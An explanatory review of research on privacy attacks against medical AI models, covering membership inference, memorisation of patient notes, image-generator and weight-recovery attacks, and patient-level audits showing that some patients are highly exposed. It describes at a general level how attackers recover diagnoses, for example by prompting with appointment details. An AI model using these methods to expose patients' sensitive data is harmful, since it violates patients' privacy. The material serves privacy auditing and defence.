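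Patients with unusual records might be easier to expose, so the team also prompted the model with a patient's age and a code that occurred only once in the training data. Two of these prompts made a sensitive diagnosis likely, but their codes, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, already come close to being the sensitive diagnosis. Among patients aged 85 and over, another small group, the test for sensitive diagnoses flagged nobody.

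There are more reliable ways to separate the two explanations. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, attached a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record before training. Nothing in the record predicts the label, so a model that recovers it must have memorised it. If π is the probability the model gives to the correct label rather than the other one, the patient's memorisation score is

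μ = 2π − 1

A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means complete confidence in the correct label. The average score was 0.97 for 1,000 patients in the training data and −0.002 for 28,560 patients outside it. The team had deliberately overfitted this model, so the experiment shows that the method can detect memorisation but does not measure how much occurs in ordinary models.

Ronaghi and colleagues instead compared patients inside and outside the training data. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they chose 200 patients from the training data and 200 from outside it. Half of each group had the diagnosis, and the groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes. They used AUC to measure how well the model's output separated patients with the diagnosis from those without it. When the prompt contained only facts such as age and occupation, the average AUC was the same for both groups,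 so the model was predicting the diagnosis from those facts. When the prompt contained the patient's name, date of birth and appointment details, the AUC was 0.22 higher on average for patients in the training data, and 0.32 higher for HIV. General medical knowledge cannot easily explain a difference of that size.

### How much the attacker must already know

Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who co-wrote the EHRMamba2 and patient-notes studies, argues that leakage should count as harmful only if the attacker needs little prior knowledge. Her example in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* is an attacker who must know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. Someone with that much of a patient's record has little reason to attack a model for more. EHRMamba2 did fairly well by this standard, since it revealed very little without part of the patient's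 record.

The rule works well when the model would only return more of what the attacker already has, but less well when it reveals an important fact the attacker lacks. In the immunotherapy example, an attacker who has a patient's routine blood test learns from the model that the patient has had cancer. People do obtain such records. According to MIT News, the US health department recorded 747 breaches in 24 months that each affected more than 500 people. The test from Jebreel and colleagues, which measures how far an attack changes the attacker's beliefs, also covers this case.

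Ronaghi and colleagues applied the idea in steps, giving the attacker a little more information at each one. To create a target, they trained Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available language model, on the notes of 26,948 patients from 192 family practices. The table shows the AUC for recovering four of the diagnoses for patients in the training data.

| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Bipolar disorder | Depression |
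|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, occupation and family | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| The same, plus name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Name, date of birth and details of last appointment | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus the reason for the visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The appointment details accounted for most of the difference. A relative or a billing clerk might know them, so this leak is serious even by Ghassemi's rule. The details of one appointment also brought out text from other visits. Outputs that contained copied text drew on nearly three of the patient's notes on average. Supplying the opening sections of the latest note raised the share of copied text to 86%, but did not make the diagnoses easier to recover overall.

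These AUCs cover only the outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. For abortion and HIV, that was about a third of outputs, averaged over all the prompts. About half of the patients in the test had the diagnosis, which also makes the attack look more accurate. When the attacker had the appointment details and the output said that a patient had had an abortion, the output was right 98% of the time. Only 7.8% of the patients in the training data had had one. At that prevalence, with the same error rates, the output would be right about 80% of the time, though this estimate is rough because it depends on very few false positives.

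The researchers also made leakage more harmful, and probably more likely, than it would be in many real systems. They chose only patients with at least one of the six diagnoses, left names in the notes and trained the model on the data three times. They didn't give the model the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. That training might suppress copying, or it might make the model more likely to answer an attacker's questions. They present their results as evidence that such leakage can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is.

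Many doctors copy text from one note into the next, so a model may be trained on the same sentence about a patient several times, which makes memorisation more likely. Of the passages the model copied that were both clinically revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Doctors also reuse standard wording for different patients, and 45% of all the passages the model copied appeared in more than one patient's notes.

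Automated checking can also exaggerate leakage. The team used GPT-5 to decide whether each output revealed a diagnosis, and it often wrongly inferred one from symptoms. A person reviewed 1,084 outputs that GPT-5 had marked positive from symptoms alone and changed 890 of them to negative. The published figures include these corrections.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested copying differently in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*. They gave language models the beginning of a text from their training data and checked whether the models continued it word for word. They found memorisation in every kind of medical training they examined, including training on hospital inpatient records. But to use this method, an attacker would already need the beginning of a patient's note, which an appointment reminder would not provide.

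### Results close to chance

Llemr is an open-source language model that answers questions about a patient's hospital record. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked the released version without retraining it. They took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data (members) and 10,000 from data its developers had held out (non-members), then measured the model's loss on each answer. The average loss was 1.96 for members and 2.22 for non-members, but the two groups overlapped so much that the attack's AUC was only 0.539. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 1.46% of members, which in this test would mean flagging 146 members and 100 non-members.

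An attacker is unlikely to know the exact wording of a training question, so the team also had ChatGPT rephrase the pairs. The AUC was almost identical, at 0.540. Another attack used only the words in each answer to which the model assigned the lowest probability, in case the leakage was confined to names, dates or rare terms. The best version reached an AUC of 0.549.

Tonekaboni and colleagues got a similar result when they tried membership inference on EHRMamba2. Members scored slightly higher than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though the attacker supplied 1,024 tokens of each patient's record. The team also tried to recover sensitive diagnoses from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent a patient, and the AUC was mostly between 0.50 and 0.57.

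These results are reassuring about the average patient, but much less so about any particular one. Neither team compared each record with reference models, the step that helped Carlini and colleagues identify many more training records at a very low false-positive rate. Nemecek and colleagues describe their study as work in progress and acknowledge that it lacks this comparison. They also scored each question-and-answer pair separately, but an attacker could combine the evidence if a patient had several pairs in the training data.

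Tests of models that generate synthetic patient records have the same weakness. These models are meant to let hospitals share realistic data without sharing real patients' records, so their developers often report a membership test. Stibbe and colleagues compared the tests for four well-known generators and found that all four differed. HALO's developers labelled the half of the records closest to the synthetic ones as members and reported the share of correct answers. CEHR-GPT's developers ignored the order of events in each record and used a fixed distance as the cut-off. PromptEHR's developers trained an attack model using a reference model and reported an AUC. Low figures for different generators therefore cannot be compared, and all four teams reported only averages.

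*Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) concludes that models generating patient measurements over time preserve privacy if they are trained on enough patients. It also warns that a badly trained generator can let an attacker detect whose records were in its training data, for instance by producing too many synthetic records that resemble a few real ones.

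### Image generators

Membership inference has worked far better against models that generate medical images. Zhao, Tokuoka and colleagues (2025) attacked diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise, in *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models*. Their attack adds noise to the target image, has the model remove it and measures how closely the result matches the original. The match tends to be closer for images in the training data.

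As with diagnostic models, some images are easier than others, whether or not the model was trained on them. A scan with a large black background is easy to restore, while fine detail is hard to restore. The team therefore divided each image into small patches and ignored the smoothest and the most detailed ones. This raised the attack's AUC from 0.877 to 0.971 on chest X-rays and from 0.861 to 0.926 on brain MRI scans. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 41% of the X-rays and 33% of the MRI scans in the training data.

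Both generators were built for the test, and there are reasons to discount each result. The MRI training images came from 16 institutions, but all the non-member images came from a different one, so the attack may have partly detected differences between hospitals or scanners rather than membership.

The X-ray test avoided this problem by dividing images from one collection at random. But its training set had only about 3,600 images, and training ran for 300,000 steps with 64 images in each, so the model processed every X-ray more than 5,000 times. Zhao and colleagues say they chose this length of training to get good images without overfitting. A generator trained on a much larger collection would process each image far less often and would probably leak less.

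The attacker must also be able to run the model on a noisy copy of the target image, which a website that returned only finished images would not allow. An attacker limited to finished images would have to search them for close copies of real scans. Dar and colleagues had already found many such copies in the output of the generators they trained.

### Finding a group of patients in a released model

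LORIS, the immunotherapy predictor hosted by the US National Cancer Institute, is much simpler than any of these systems. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each of a patient's details by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the model's output, the *x* values describe the patient and the *b* values are the weights. Changing one *x* value by one unit changes the left-hand side by exactly that value's weight, so an attacker who can query the model freely can work out the weights one at a time. The LORIS website makes this harder because it converts the output to a response probability and rounds it, but Pareja Monturiol and colleagues could still estimate the weights.

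The researchers then trained thousands of similar models on different combinations of six published groups of patients, and trained an attack model to identify from a model's weights which groups it had been trained on. With the weights that LORIS's developers had published, the attack gave the correct group a probability of 1.000 and every other group less than 0.001. With the weights estimated from the website, it gave the correct group 0.994, but it also gave 0.814 to a group that LORIS had not been trained on. Both groups came from the same dataset, which the developers had divided into training and test patients. The attack on the public website therefore identified the source of the data more reliably than the exact set of patients.

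The developers had already said which group they used, so the attack did not expose a secret. The attacker also needed the data for every candidate group. The attack would matter more if a hospital had not disclosed whose records it used, or if the group was small and everyone in it had the same rare disease.

To test the attack on a small group, the researchers trained their own models on either the 964 patients used for LORIS or those patients plus 35 people with rare tumours. The table shows how often the attack correctly detected whether the 35 had been included. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

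| Model | Attacker sees only yes-or-no predictions | Attacker sees probabilities | Attacker sees the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained once | 60% | 62% | 71% |
| Logistic regression, averaged over many runs | 51% | 92% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 53% | 54% | 52% |

The averaged models matter most here because the developers of LORIS also trained their model many times on different parts of the data and averaged the weights. This is a common way to make a medical model more stable. Averaging removes much of the random variation between training runs, so the effect of adding or removing a group of patients is easier to see. In the formula for a record's AUC, this would shrink the standard deviations and leave the distance between the means the same. In these experiments, averaging made almost no difference to how well the models predicted a patient's response.

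The attack hardly worked against the neural network in this test, but it did much better against neural networks when it had to identify all six groups. With access to the probabilities, it was right about 86% of the time, compared with 91% against logistic regressions trained once and 99% against averaged ones. The team also tried a defence that converts the finished model into another mathematical form, called a tensor train.

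## June and July 2026: the patient-level study

On 24 June 2026, *Nature* published a paper in which Knolle and colleagues applied the per-record test to diagnostic models. The paper is free to read, according to Nature Asia's *健康科学:医療用AIモデルがもたらすプライバシー上のリスク* (2026), the Japanese version of the journal's press release.

Knolle told Physics World that he had asked himself whether he would contribute his own data to train a medical model. The average risk across all patients is a poor guide to that decision, because each patient wants to know the risk to their own scan.

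### Seven datasets

The team used seven large datasets of real clinical data, covering medical images, electrocardiograms and electronic health records. Physics World reports that one contains 21,799 electrocardiograms and another 377,110 chest radiographs. These figures match PTB-XL and MIMIC-CXR-JPG, which are de-identified public collections. Digital Health Insights' *In AI training data, underrepresented populations face greater privacy risks* (2026) lists six types of data: chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal images, skin images, electrocardiograms and health records. If that list is complete, at least two of the seven datasets hold the same type of data, and TUM's statement that each model relied on a different type is slightly simplified.

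The variety of data matters for how far the result generalises, because skin photographs, heart tracings and tables of test results have little in common. If only X-ray models had leaked, the cause might have been something peculiar to X-rays or to one hospital's archive.

### Two hundred models, each trained on half the patients

Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Askari and Golnari followed this design in their chest X-ray audit, and their account shows how it works:

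1. Divide the patients at random, 200 times over, so that each patient falls into exactly 100 of the training halves. Train one model on each half, with the same settings every time.
2. Submit every record to all 200 models and calculate its AUC from the 100 that trained on the patient and the 100 that did not.
3. Combine the AUCs of a patient's records into one figure. Askari and Golnari took the highest.

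The audit is practical because it uses the same 200 models for every patient. Askari and Golnari audited 10,500 patients, so training a separate set of 200 for each would have taken 2.1 million models. Auditing larger networks still takes a lot of computation. In September, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), largely the same team as in the *Nature* study, published a follow-up, *Memorisation bias in medical AI*. They report that patient-level attacks take a lot of computation to evaluate. To test a privacy defence, they had to cut their networks from 14 million parameters to 1.9 million.

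The study splits each model's data by patient because two X-rays of the same person look alike. If a model trained on only one of them, it might still respond to the second partly because of what it learned from the first. An auditor who counted the second X-ray as a non-member would then underestimate the patient's exposure. The same problem would arise even in a split by patient if a patient appeared in the dataset under two different codes.

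The models also differ in which other patients they trained on, but random division mostly evens this out. On average, any other patient's data will have been used to train 50 of the 100 models trained on the first patient and 50 of the 100 others. Either number will rarely differ from 50 by more than about seven.

The noise in each AUC is too small to explain near-perfect scores. With 100 models on each side, a record that leaks nothing will usually score between 0.42 and 0.58, and even among hundreds of thousands of such records, none would reach 0.98 by chance.

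The auditor also uses the same models to calculate the average. In Askari and Golnari's version, each model is the target once, with the other 199 as reference models, and the auditor pools all the scores into a single AUC. The same attack on the same models can therefore produce a low average even when a patient is highly exposed.

### Near-certainty for some patients

Knolle and colleagues report near-perfect success against individual patients, "even when the aggregate performance does not substantially deviate from random guessing". TUM adds that the attacks failed for "a large proportion of the datasets". "Datasets" is probably a mistranslation, because the German word *Datensatz* can mean either a dataset or a single record, and the rest of the sentence is about patients. If so, TUM means that the attack failed on a large share of the records and was nearly always right about a few,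 not that most of the seven collections were safe.

An attacker who picked a patient at random would in many cases learn almost nothing. Nature Asia obscures this by reporting that the attacks succeeded with almost no error against "those targeted", which suggests that they would work equally well on any patient. 赵 (2026) repeated the claim for Chinese readers in *医疗AI模型存在隐私风险*.

How useful a "near-perfect" AUC is to an attacker also depends on its exact value. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the attack on Patient R, with an AUC of 0.98, caught fewer than half of the models that had trained on the record. With an AUC of 0.999, it would catch about 90%, if the scores are normally distributed.

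### Larger models expose more patients

The number of highly exposed patients rose substantially with model capacity, meaning how much a model can fit. Neither the abstract nor the universities' statements include a figure for the rise. Digital Health Insights reports that the share of patients with near-perfect attack success went from 1 in 10,000 "in the smallest datasets" to 1 in 10 "in the largest models tested". "Datasets" is probably a mistake for "models", since the same sentence begins by comparing large models with small ones. No other account confirms the figures, so they are best treated as a rough indication.

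If they are right, the number of people affected in an archive of 50,000 patients would be 5,000 (one in ten) rather than five (1 in 10,000). If one patient in ten had an AUC of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the mean would rise to 0.55, still low enough for an auditor to dismiss. At 1 in 10,000, the mean would be 0.50005, and no audit of averages could detect the problem.

Askari and Golnari's audit is an independent check on the effect of capacity. They left existing networks, called encoders, unchanged and used them to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers. They trained a small final part, or head, to turn those numbers into a probability for each finding. The simpler head was linear, like LORIS, and the larger one had an extra layer of 512 units. With the RAD-DINO encoder and 14 findings, this gives about 11,000 adjustable parameters for the linear head and 400,000 for the larger one.

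| Dataset and encoder | Linear head: pooled AUC | Linear head: patients at 0.9 or above | Larger head: pooled AUC | Larger head: patients at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, BiomedCLIP | 0.568 | 0.0% | 0.698 | 2.9% |
| CheXpert, DINOv2 | 0.653 | 0.6% | 0.827 | 28.3% |
| CheXpert, RAD-DINO | 0.694 | 1.4% | 0.907 | 59.6% |
| NIH ChestX-ray14, BiomedCLIP | 0.566 | 0.1% | 0.618 | 1.1% |
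| NIH ChestX-ray14, RAD-DINO | 0.692 | 1.5% | 0.810 | 16.8% |

The larger head exposed more patients in every row. The third row probably overstates the risk, because RAD-DINO's developers had already used CheXpert images to train the encoder.

The table also qualifies the claim about averages. Where many patients were exposed, the pooled AUC was also high, and a competent auditor would not have called a model with an AUC of 0.907 safe. In the two rows where the linear head's average was closest to guessing, at most about one patient in a thousand, or roughly ten of the 10,500, reached 0.9. The average therefore hid only a few exposed patients in these tests. The largest gap between average and individual risk may depend on training whole networks on patient data, as many developers do, rather than only a small head.

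Knolle told Physics World that larger models pick up more detail, which produces the small changes in probability that the attack exploits. In a linear head, the same few weights determine the output for every patient, so raising the probability for one unusual X-ray changes the output for many others, and training tends not to make that change. A larger network has enough parameters to change its output for one X-ray while barely affecting the others.

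Size only partly determines capacity, however. In their September follow-up, Knolle and colleagues compared three kinds of model on records from a hospital emergency department. They measured the share of training records on which the predictions changed detectably when the patient's data was included in training. It was 0.77% for logistic regression, 3.61% for a neural network and 93.53% for a random forest, an older method that averages the answers of many decision trees. Hospitals that use random forests because they seem simpler than neural networks may be taking on more privacy risk.

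These percentages are not attack success rates, because a researcher with 100 models on each side can detect a shift far too small to help an attacker who sees only one target. For example, a shift of half a standard deviation would be obvious in that comparison but would give the attacker an AUC of only about 0.64.

### How the audit can inflate the figures

The 200 models all draw on one pool of patients, and any two share about half their training data, so they are more alike than models trained at different hospitals would be. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, showed that sharing data this way inflates estimates of risk. The scores vary less from model to model than they would if each model had a fresh set of patients, so the "in" and "out" curves look narrower and overlap less.

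If each model trains on a share *r* of the pool, a standard result in sampling theory implies that the measured variance is about 1 − *r* times what it should be. When each model trains on half the pool, the variance is half what it should be, and the standard deviation is about 71% of its proper value. Correcting for this lowers an AUC of 0.90 to 0.82, 0.98 to 0.93, and 0.999 to 0.986.

This correction can be too large, because some of the variation comes from the training procedure, such as its random starting numbers, and a shared pool does not reduce that part. Jälkö and colleagues suggest separating the two sources of variation by training models on two different shares of the pool. For most patients, the true figure should lie between the measured figure and the fully corrected one.

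The problem is general, and the *Nature* study has the type of design they describe. Its central result still holds, since a patient with an AUC close to 1 remains highly exposed after correction. The number of such patients is less certain. The correction lowers an AUC of 0.9 to 0.82, so many of the patients counted above a 0.9 cut-off could fall below it.

### What an attacker needs

According to Kaissis, an attacker needs access to the target model, the record in question, and computing equipment that can run models on the same type of data. Most outsiders cannot reach a model that runs only inside a hospital, but staff, contractors and anyone who has broken into the network can. The attacker also needs the model's probabilities, so a system that shows doctors only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" reveals much less.

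An attacker needs less computing power than an auditor, who needs models trained with and without every patient. The attacker can use the lighter version of LiRA and reuse the same models for each new target.

Kaissis's list omits the requirement that the attacker know or guess how the developers labelled the record, because the audit's score depends on the probability of the correct label. This is easy for an X-ray with obvious pneumonia. In the team's own immunotherapy example, however, the label is presumably the treatment outcome, which a routine blood test does not reveal. The attacker could try both possible outcomes, but that would increase the chance of a false alarm.

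It is less clear how closely the attacker's record must match the one in the training data. Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ ставит диагнозы, а заодно сдаёт пациентов*, a report for a Russian security news site, that part of a blood test or a fragment of an electrocardiogram may be enough. The audit did not measure this, because its attacker submits the exact record that the model trained on, which is the easiest case. An attacker missing half the values would have to guess them, and each wrong guess would make the record less like the original.

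### Later records from the same patient

The September follow-up gives some idea of what happens when the attacker has a different record of the right person. Knolle and colleagues split patients' histories by date and trained 200 models on the earlier records, again with a random half of the patients in each. They then tested the models on later records that none of them had trained on. The four datasets covered electrocardiograms, chest X-rays and emergency department records.

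For each later record, the researchers compared the predictions of the 100 models trained on that patient's earlier records with those of the other 100. They tested whether predictions from different groups differed more than predictions from the same group. As a control, they also sorted the models into two groups at random and found no significant difference for any record.

With the real groups, predictions changed for a minority of later records. On the emergency department data, the random forest's predictions changed for 1,469 of 65,402 later records (2.25%), compared with 93.53% of the records it had trained on. Logistic regression's predictions changed for only 25 later records. If a model trained on a patient's blood test from five years ago, an attacker who holds last month's test would therefore usually learn little from the model's predictions.

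Some predictions moved by more than 70 percentage points. In one collection of electrocardiograms from 1.8 million patients, the team also detected effects on tracings recorded more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. Relatively few patients had such long histories, so the evidence for those intervals is thin.

The researchers were more interested here in patients than in attackers, because a patient may one day be examined by a model that trained on their old data. In their example, a woman named Alice contributed three electrocardiograms with a normal rhythm and returns years later with a heart attack. A model that has memorised her healthy tracings gives the heart attack a lower probability than a model that never trained on her data, and a doctor relying on it might miss the diagnosis. The researchers call this effect memorisation bias.

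To test this, the team simulated using the models on returning patients. Models trained on patients' past data caught significantly fewer cases than models trained without it when those patients came back with a new condition. They did better at both detecting disease and ruling it out when the patients' condition had not changed. A hospital that tested a model mostly on unchanged returning patients would therefore overrate it.

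Knolle and colleagues describe the number of missed diagnoses as modest. They deliberately used a data split with more new conditions than usual, so their results show that the effect exists but not how often it would occur in a clinic. They studied the models without a doctor to overrule them.

Medical models are often used on patients whose data they were trained on. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens. A hospital could in principle avoid using a model on these patients, but de-identification makes them hard to find. Keeping a list of them would solve this, but anyone who obtained the list would know whose data the model was trained on without running an attack.

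### Reports and overstatements

Most reports appeared within a week of the study's publication. Several of them went beyond what the researchers had shown. The MCML (2026), a Munich machine-learning centre that Daniel Rückert directs, circulated TUM's account on 2 July. In that account, Rückert, one of the study's two senior authors, calls the risk "not a tolerable" one.

The most serious error is in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients*, an entry with AI-generated text, describes the study as evidence of "actual privacy breaches" and classes it as an incident in which harm has already occurred. The study was a research audit. The team trained the models on established research datasets and randomly chose which patients each model would use, so a successful attack revealed only what the team already knew. The audit shows that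 such a breach is possible, which makes it a hazard under the monitor's own definitions. The OECD does attach a notice that the information should not be reported as its official view.

TUM's statement quotes Knolle as saying that his team examined individual risk "for the first time". In the paper's abstract, the team more carefully describes the work as "one of the first" patient-level audits of diagnostic models, and Ntumba uses the same wording for Imperial. The more careful claim is right, because Carlini and colleagues had already built their attack around individual records. Jälkö and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Aerni and colleagues, in which an attack detected one record 99.9% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the average over all records was 4%. Knolle and colleagues added evidence from medicine, across many kinds of clinical data and with patients as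 the unit of analysis.

Physics World also overstates the contrast with earlier work by reporting that previous attacks had done no better than chance. That was true of some tests, but Sarkar and colleagues' attack on a note classifier and Zhao and colleagues' attack on image generators had done much better.

The attacker already knows which patient a record belongs to, so other reports were misleading when they suggested that an attack could reveal patients' identities. Nature Asia warns that people may be "identified in cyber-attacks", and 정 (2026), in *AI 학습 의료 데이터, 사이버 공격에 전방위 취약* ("Medical data used to train AI is vulnerable to cyberattack on all sides"), told Korean readers that patients' identities could be exposed. The study did not test other kinds of attack, and Knolle told Physics World that he plans to look at generative models next.

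Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Datenschutzrisiken von medizinischen KI-Modellen sind nicht für alle gleich* (2026), written for German doctors, was more cautious. It reported that contributors could face a previously underestimated risk, and that the study found indications that some groups of patients are more exposed than others. *Nature* returned to the subject on 4 August with *Privacy risks from medical AI tools are not shared equally* (2026), which emphasized that the patients most vulnerable to these attacks are those who differ from the majority.

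## July to November 2026: which patients are most exposed, and why

The patients at greatest risk from membership inference tend to come from groups that are rare in the training data. Knolle and colleagues found this pattern when they grouped patients by disease status, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol. Knolle told Physics World that under-represented minorities "tend to be over-represented" in the top 1% of risk.

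Whether a group is under-represented depends on the dataset. Nature Asia counts people of "the less-common gender" as under-represented, and these might be women in one hospital's records and men in another's. A patient can also stand out because of the imaging protocol, which is how staff took the scan, including the machine settings. TUM also mentions anatomical features that are rare in the data. Patients therefore can't judge their risk without knowing whose records the developers used alongside theirs.

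### What the emergency department figures mean

In one emergency department dataset, records from Black patients were 31% more common among the highest-risk records than in the dataset as a whole, according to Digital Health Insights. Records from cancer patients were 18% more common, and those from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common.

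If the highest-risk records are the top 1%, the cut-off Knolle mentioned, they include 10 of every 1,000 records overall, but about 13 per 1,000 for Black patients, 12 for cancer patients and 23 for Medicaid patients. Nearly 98% of Medicaid patients' records are still outside the top 1%, so insurance status is a poor guide to whether a particular patient is exposed.

The 126% figure compares Medicaid patients with the whole dataset, which includes them, so the gap between them and everyone else is wider. If Medicaid patients made up 20% of the records, for example, about 7 of every 1,000 other records would be in the top 1%, and a Medicaid patient's record would be 3.3 times as likely to be there.

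The top 1% is a relative ranking, so every dataset has one, even if the model leaks nothing. In the chest X-ray audit by Askari and Golnari, the patient-level AUC at this cut-off was 0.725 for one model and rounded to 1.000 for another. At an AUC of 0.725, an attack with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would detect a patient's record in only about 1% of the models trained on it. A group can therefore be heavily over-represented in the top 1% even if all its members are fairly safe.

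The three groups also overlap, since one person can be Black, have cancer and be on Medicaid, so multiplying the percentages would be a mistake. Some of the excess among Medicaid patients may be due to age or illness, particularly if insurance was not among the model's inputs.

Chance matters more in small groups. A group with 500 records should have about five in the top 1%, but chance alone would put nine or more there about 7% of the time, and nine would be an 80% excess. In Imperial's account, Ntumba describes patients from under-represented groups as "significantly more likely to be identified", but the three emergency department figures are reported without margins of error.

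### Why small groups might leak more

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, derive a reason for small groups to be more exposed. They ask how much a model's score on a person's record changes when that record is added to the training data. For a smooth model such as logistic regression, adding one record to *n* others shifts the parameters by roughly

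(1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ × *g*

Here *g* is the direction and strength of the record's own effect on the parameters, and the effect is stronger if the model fits the record badly. *H* measures how firmly the data as a whole fix the parameters, averaged over all the groups and weighted by group size.

Suppose that only a patient's own group affects the part of the model that matters for that patient. A group of *n*₉ members contributes a share *n*₉/*n* of *H*. Replacing *H* with this share cancels the *n*, so the change in the score becomes proportional to 1/*n*₉. A patient in a group of 100 would then affect their own score 100 times as much as a similar patient in a group of 10,000.

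This exaggerates the attacker's gain, because scores in a small group also vary more from model to model: they depend heavily on which other members were in the training data. As usual in sampling, that variation grows in proportion to 1/√*n*₉. The AUC depends on the ratio of the change to the variation, which also grows only as 1/√*n*₉. In the example, the gap between the "in" and "out" curves would be about 10 times as wide in standard deviations, instead of 100.

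The assumption that the groups are separate matters more. Suleymanov and colleagues say it holds if the groups have clearly different data, if different parts of the model specialise in different groups, or if each group's own members determine how the model divides the cases near them. Separation is plausible for patients with a rare disease that looks unlike anything else, but much less so for Medicaid patients, whose X-rays and blood tests mostly resemble other people's. If two groups' data look the same, the groups share the same parameters, and what matters is the size of the whole dataset.

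Suleymanov and colleagues also tested subgroups in six real datasets and an artificial one, and the smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed. Only one of the real datasets, a US survey of medical spending, concerns health. In that survey, a large subgroup of non-white people had a lower risk than the small subgroups, which suggests that a subgroup's size mattered more than social disadvantage.

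Part of the effect may be an artefact of how the researchers chose cut-offs. In two of their three attacks, they used the cut-off that worked best on the people under attack, and with few people, some cut-off will do well by chance. For a model that leaks nothing, the best cut-off would be right about 58% of the time on average with 25 members and 25 non-members, but 52% with 500 of each. The team averaged over 20 runs, which makes the results more stable but does not remove this bias. Their version of the likelihood-ratio attack may avoid the problem, but it fits one pair of curves to each subgroup, so it measures a subgroup's average risk and could miss a few highly exposed people.

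### The same patients under different models

A patient's exposure also depends on how the developers trained the model. In Askari and Golnari's audit, 59.6% of CheXpert patients had an AUC of 0.9 or more with the larger head on the RAD-DINO encoder, compared with 1.4% with the linear head. The larger head was no better at diagnosis, with a diagnostic AUC of 0.766 compared with 0.772 for the linear head.

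Askari and Golnari then varied the width of the head and the length of training. The table shows one run of this experiment on CheXpert with RAD-DINO. An epoch is roughly one pass through the training data.

| Head | Epochs | Diagnostic AUC | Pooled attack AUC | Patients at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30 | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| 8 hidden units | 30 | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.0% |
| 64 hidden units | 30 | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.0% |
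| 512 hidden units | 5 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| 512 hidden units | 30 | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

Training the largest head for 30 epochs instead of five exposed about 20 times as many patients without improving diagnosis. Size alone is a poor predictor of leakage, since the head with 64 units has nearly five times as many adjustable parameters as the linear head but leaked about as much. The briefly trained large head exposed twice as many patients as the linear head, although both had the same pooled AUC.

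RAD-DINO's earlier training on CheXpert images may have raised these figures, and Askari and Golnari treat them as an upper bound for an encoder designed for X-rays. The audit tests only whether a patient was in the heads' training data, so it would not detect anything the encoder had already memorised about these patients. The larger head also exposed far more patients than the linear one on NIH ChestX-ray14, the other X-ray collection, though the increase was smaller than on CheXpert.

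### Does recognising a patient's race or sex expose them?

AI models can infer a patient's age and sex from a chest X-ray, as well as self-reported race, which doctors cannot infer this way. A model that holds this information might make patients easier to single out. If so, removing it might reduce both privacy risk and discrimination.

To test this, Askari and Golnari trained simple classifiers to predict sex, age group and race from the encoders' output. With RAD-DINO on CheXpert, the classifiers had an AUC of 1.00 for sex, 0.90 for age and 0.78 for race. Each patient's encoding score was the probability the classifier gave to their true group, corrected for how common the group was. Askari and Golnari then checked whether patients with high encoding scores were also easier to detect as members.

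Patients with higher encoding scores were not meaningfully more exposed. Because a failure to find a correlation can result from noisy data, Askari and Golnari used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that any effect is small. To pass, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation had to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the encoding score had to explain less than 1% of the differences in exposure between patients. All 72 tests on CheXpert passed. The strongest correlation was 0.035, which would account for about 0.1% of the differences. The tests are not independent, because they reuse the same patients, but they cover three encoders and several kinds of head.

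On NIH ChestX-ray14, six of 28 tests failed the correlation criterion. All six concerned age in fully trained larger heads, and the correlations were negative, between −0.145 and −0.088. In these tests, patients whose age the model encoded more strongly were slightly harder to detect, the opposite of the suspected pattern.

These results are compatible with the group differences Knolle and colleagues found. A white man whose sex and race are easy to read from his X-ray has a high encoding score but may belong to the largest group in the data. Askari and Golnari also adjusted for group size, the number of findings on a patient's X-rays and how unusual the images were. If minority patients are more exposed because their groups are small or their scans are unusual, the adjustment would remove that effect.

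A correlation over all patients can also be close to zero even when a group is heavily over-represented among the most exposed. Suppose a group makes up 10% of patients and is over-represented by 126% in the most exposed 1%, but is otherwise spread evenly through the ranking. The correlation between group membership and exposure rank would be only about 0.007. The group would easily pass an equivalence test with limits of ±0.1, even though its members were more than twice as likely as the average patient to be in the most exposed 1%.

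### Erasing demographic information

Askari and Golnari next removed the demographic information directly with LEACE, which alters an encoder's output so that a linear classifier can no longer recover chosen attributes from it. They erased sex, race and age together on CheXpert, then retrained all the heads and attacked them again.

| Encoder and head | Pooled attack AUC before | Pooled attack AUC after |
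|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| BiomedCLIP, larger | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.694 | 0.695 |
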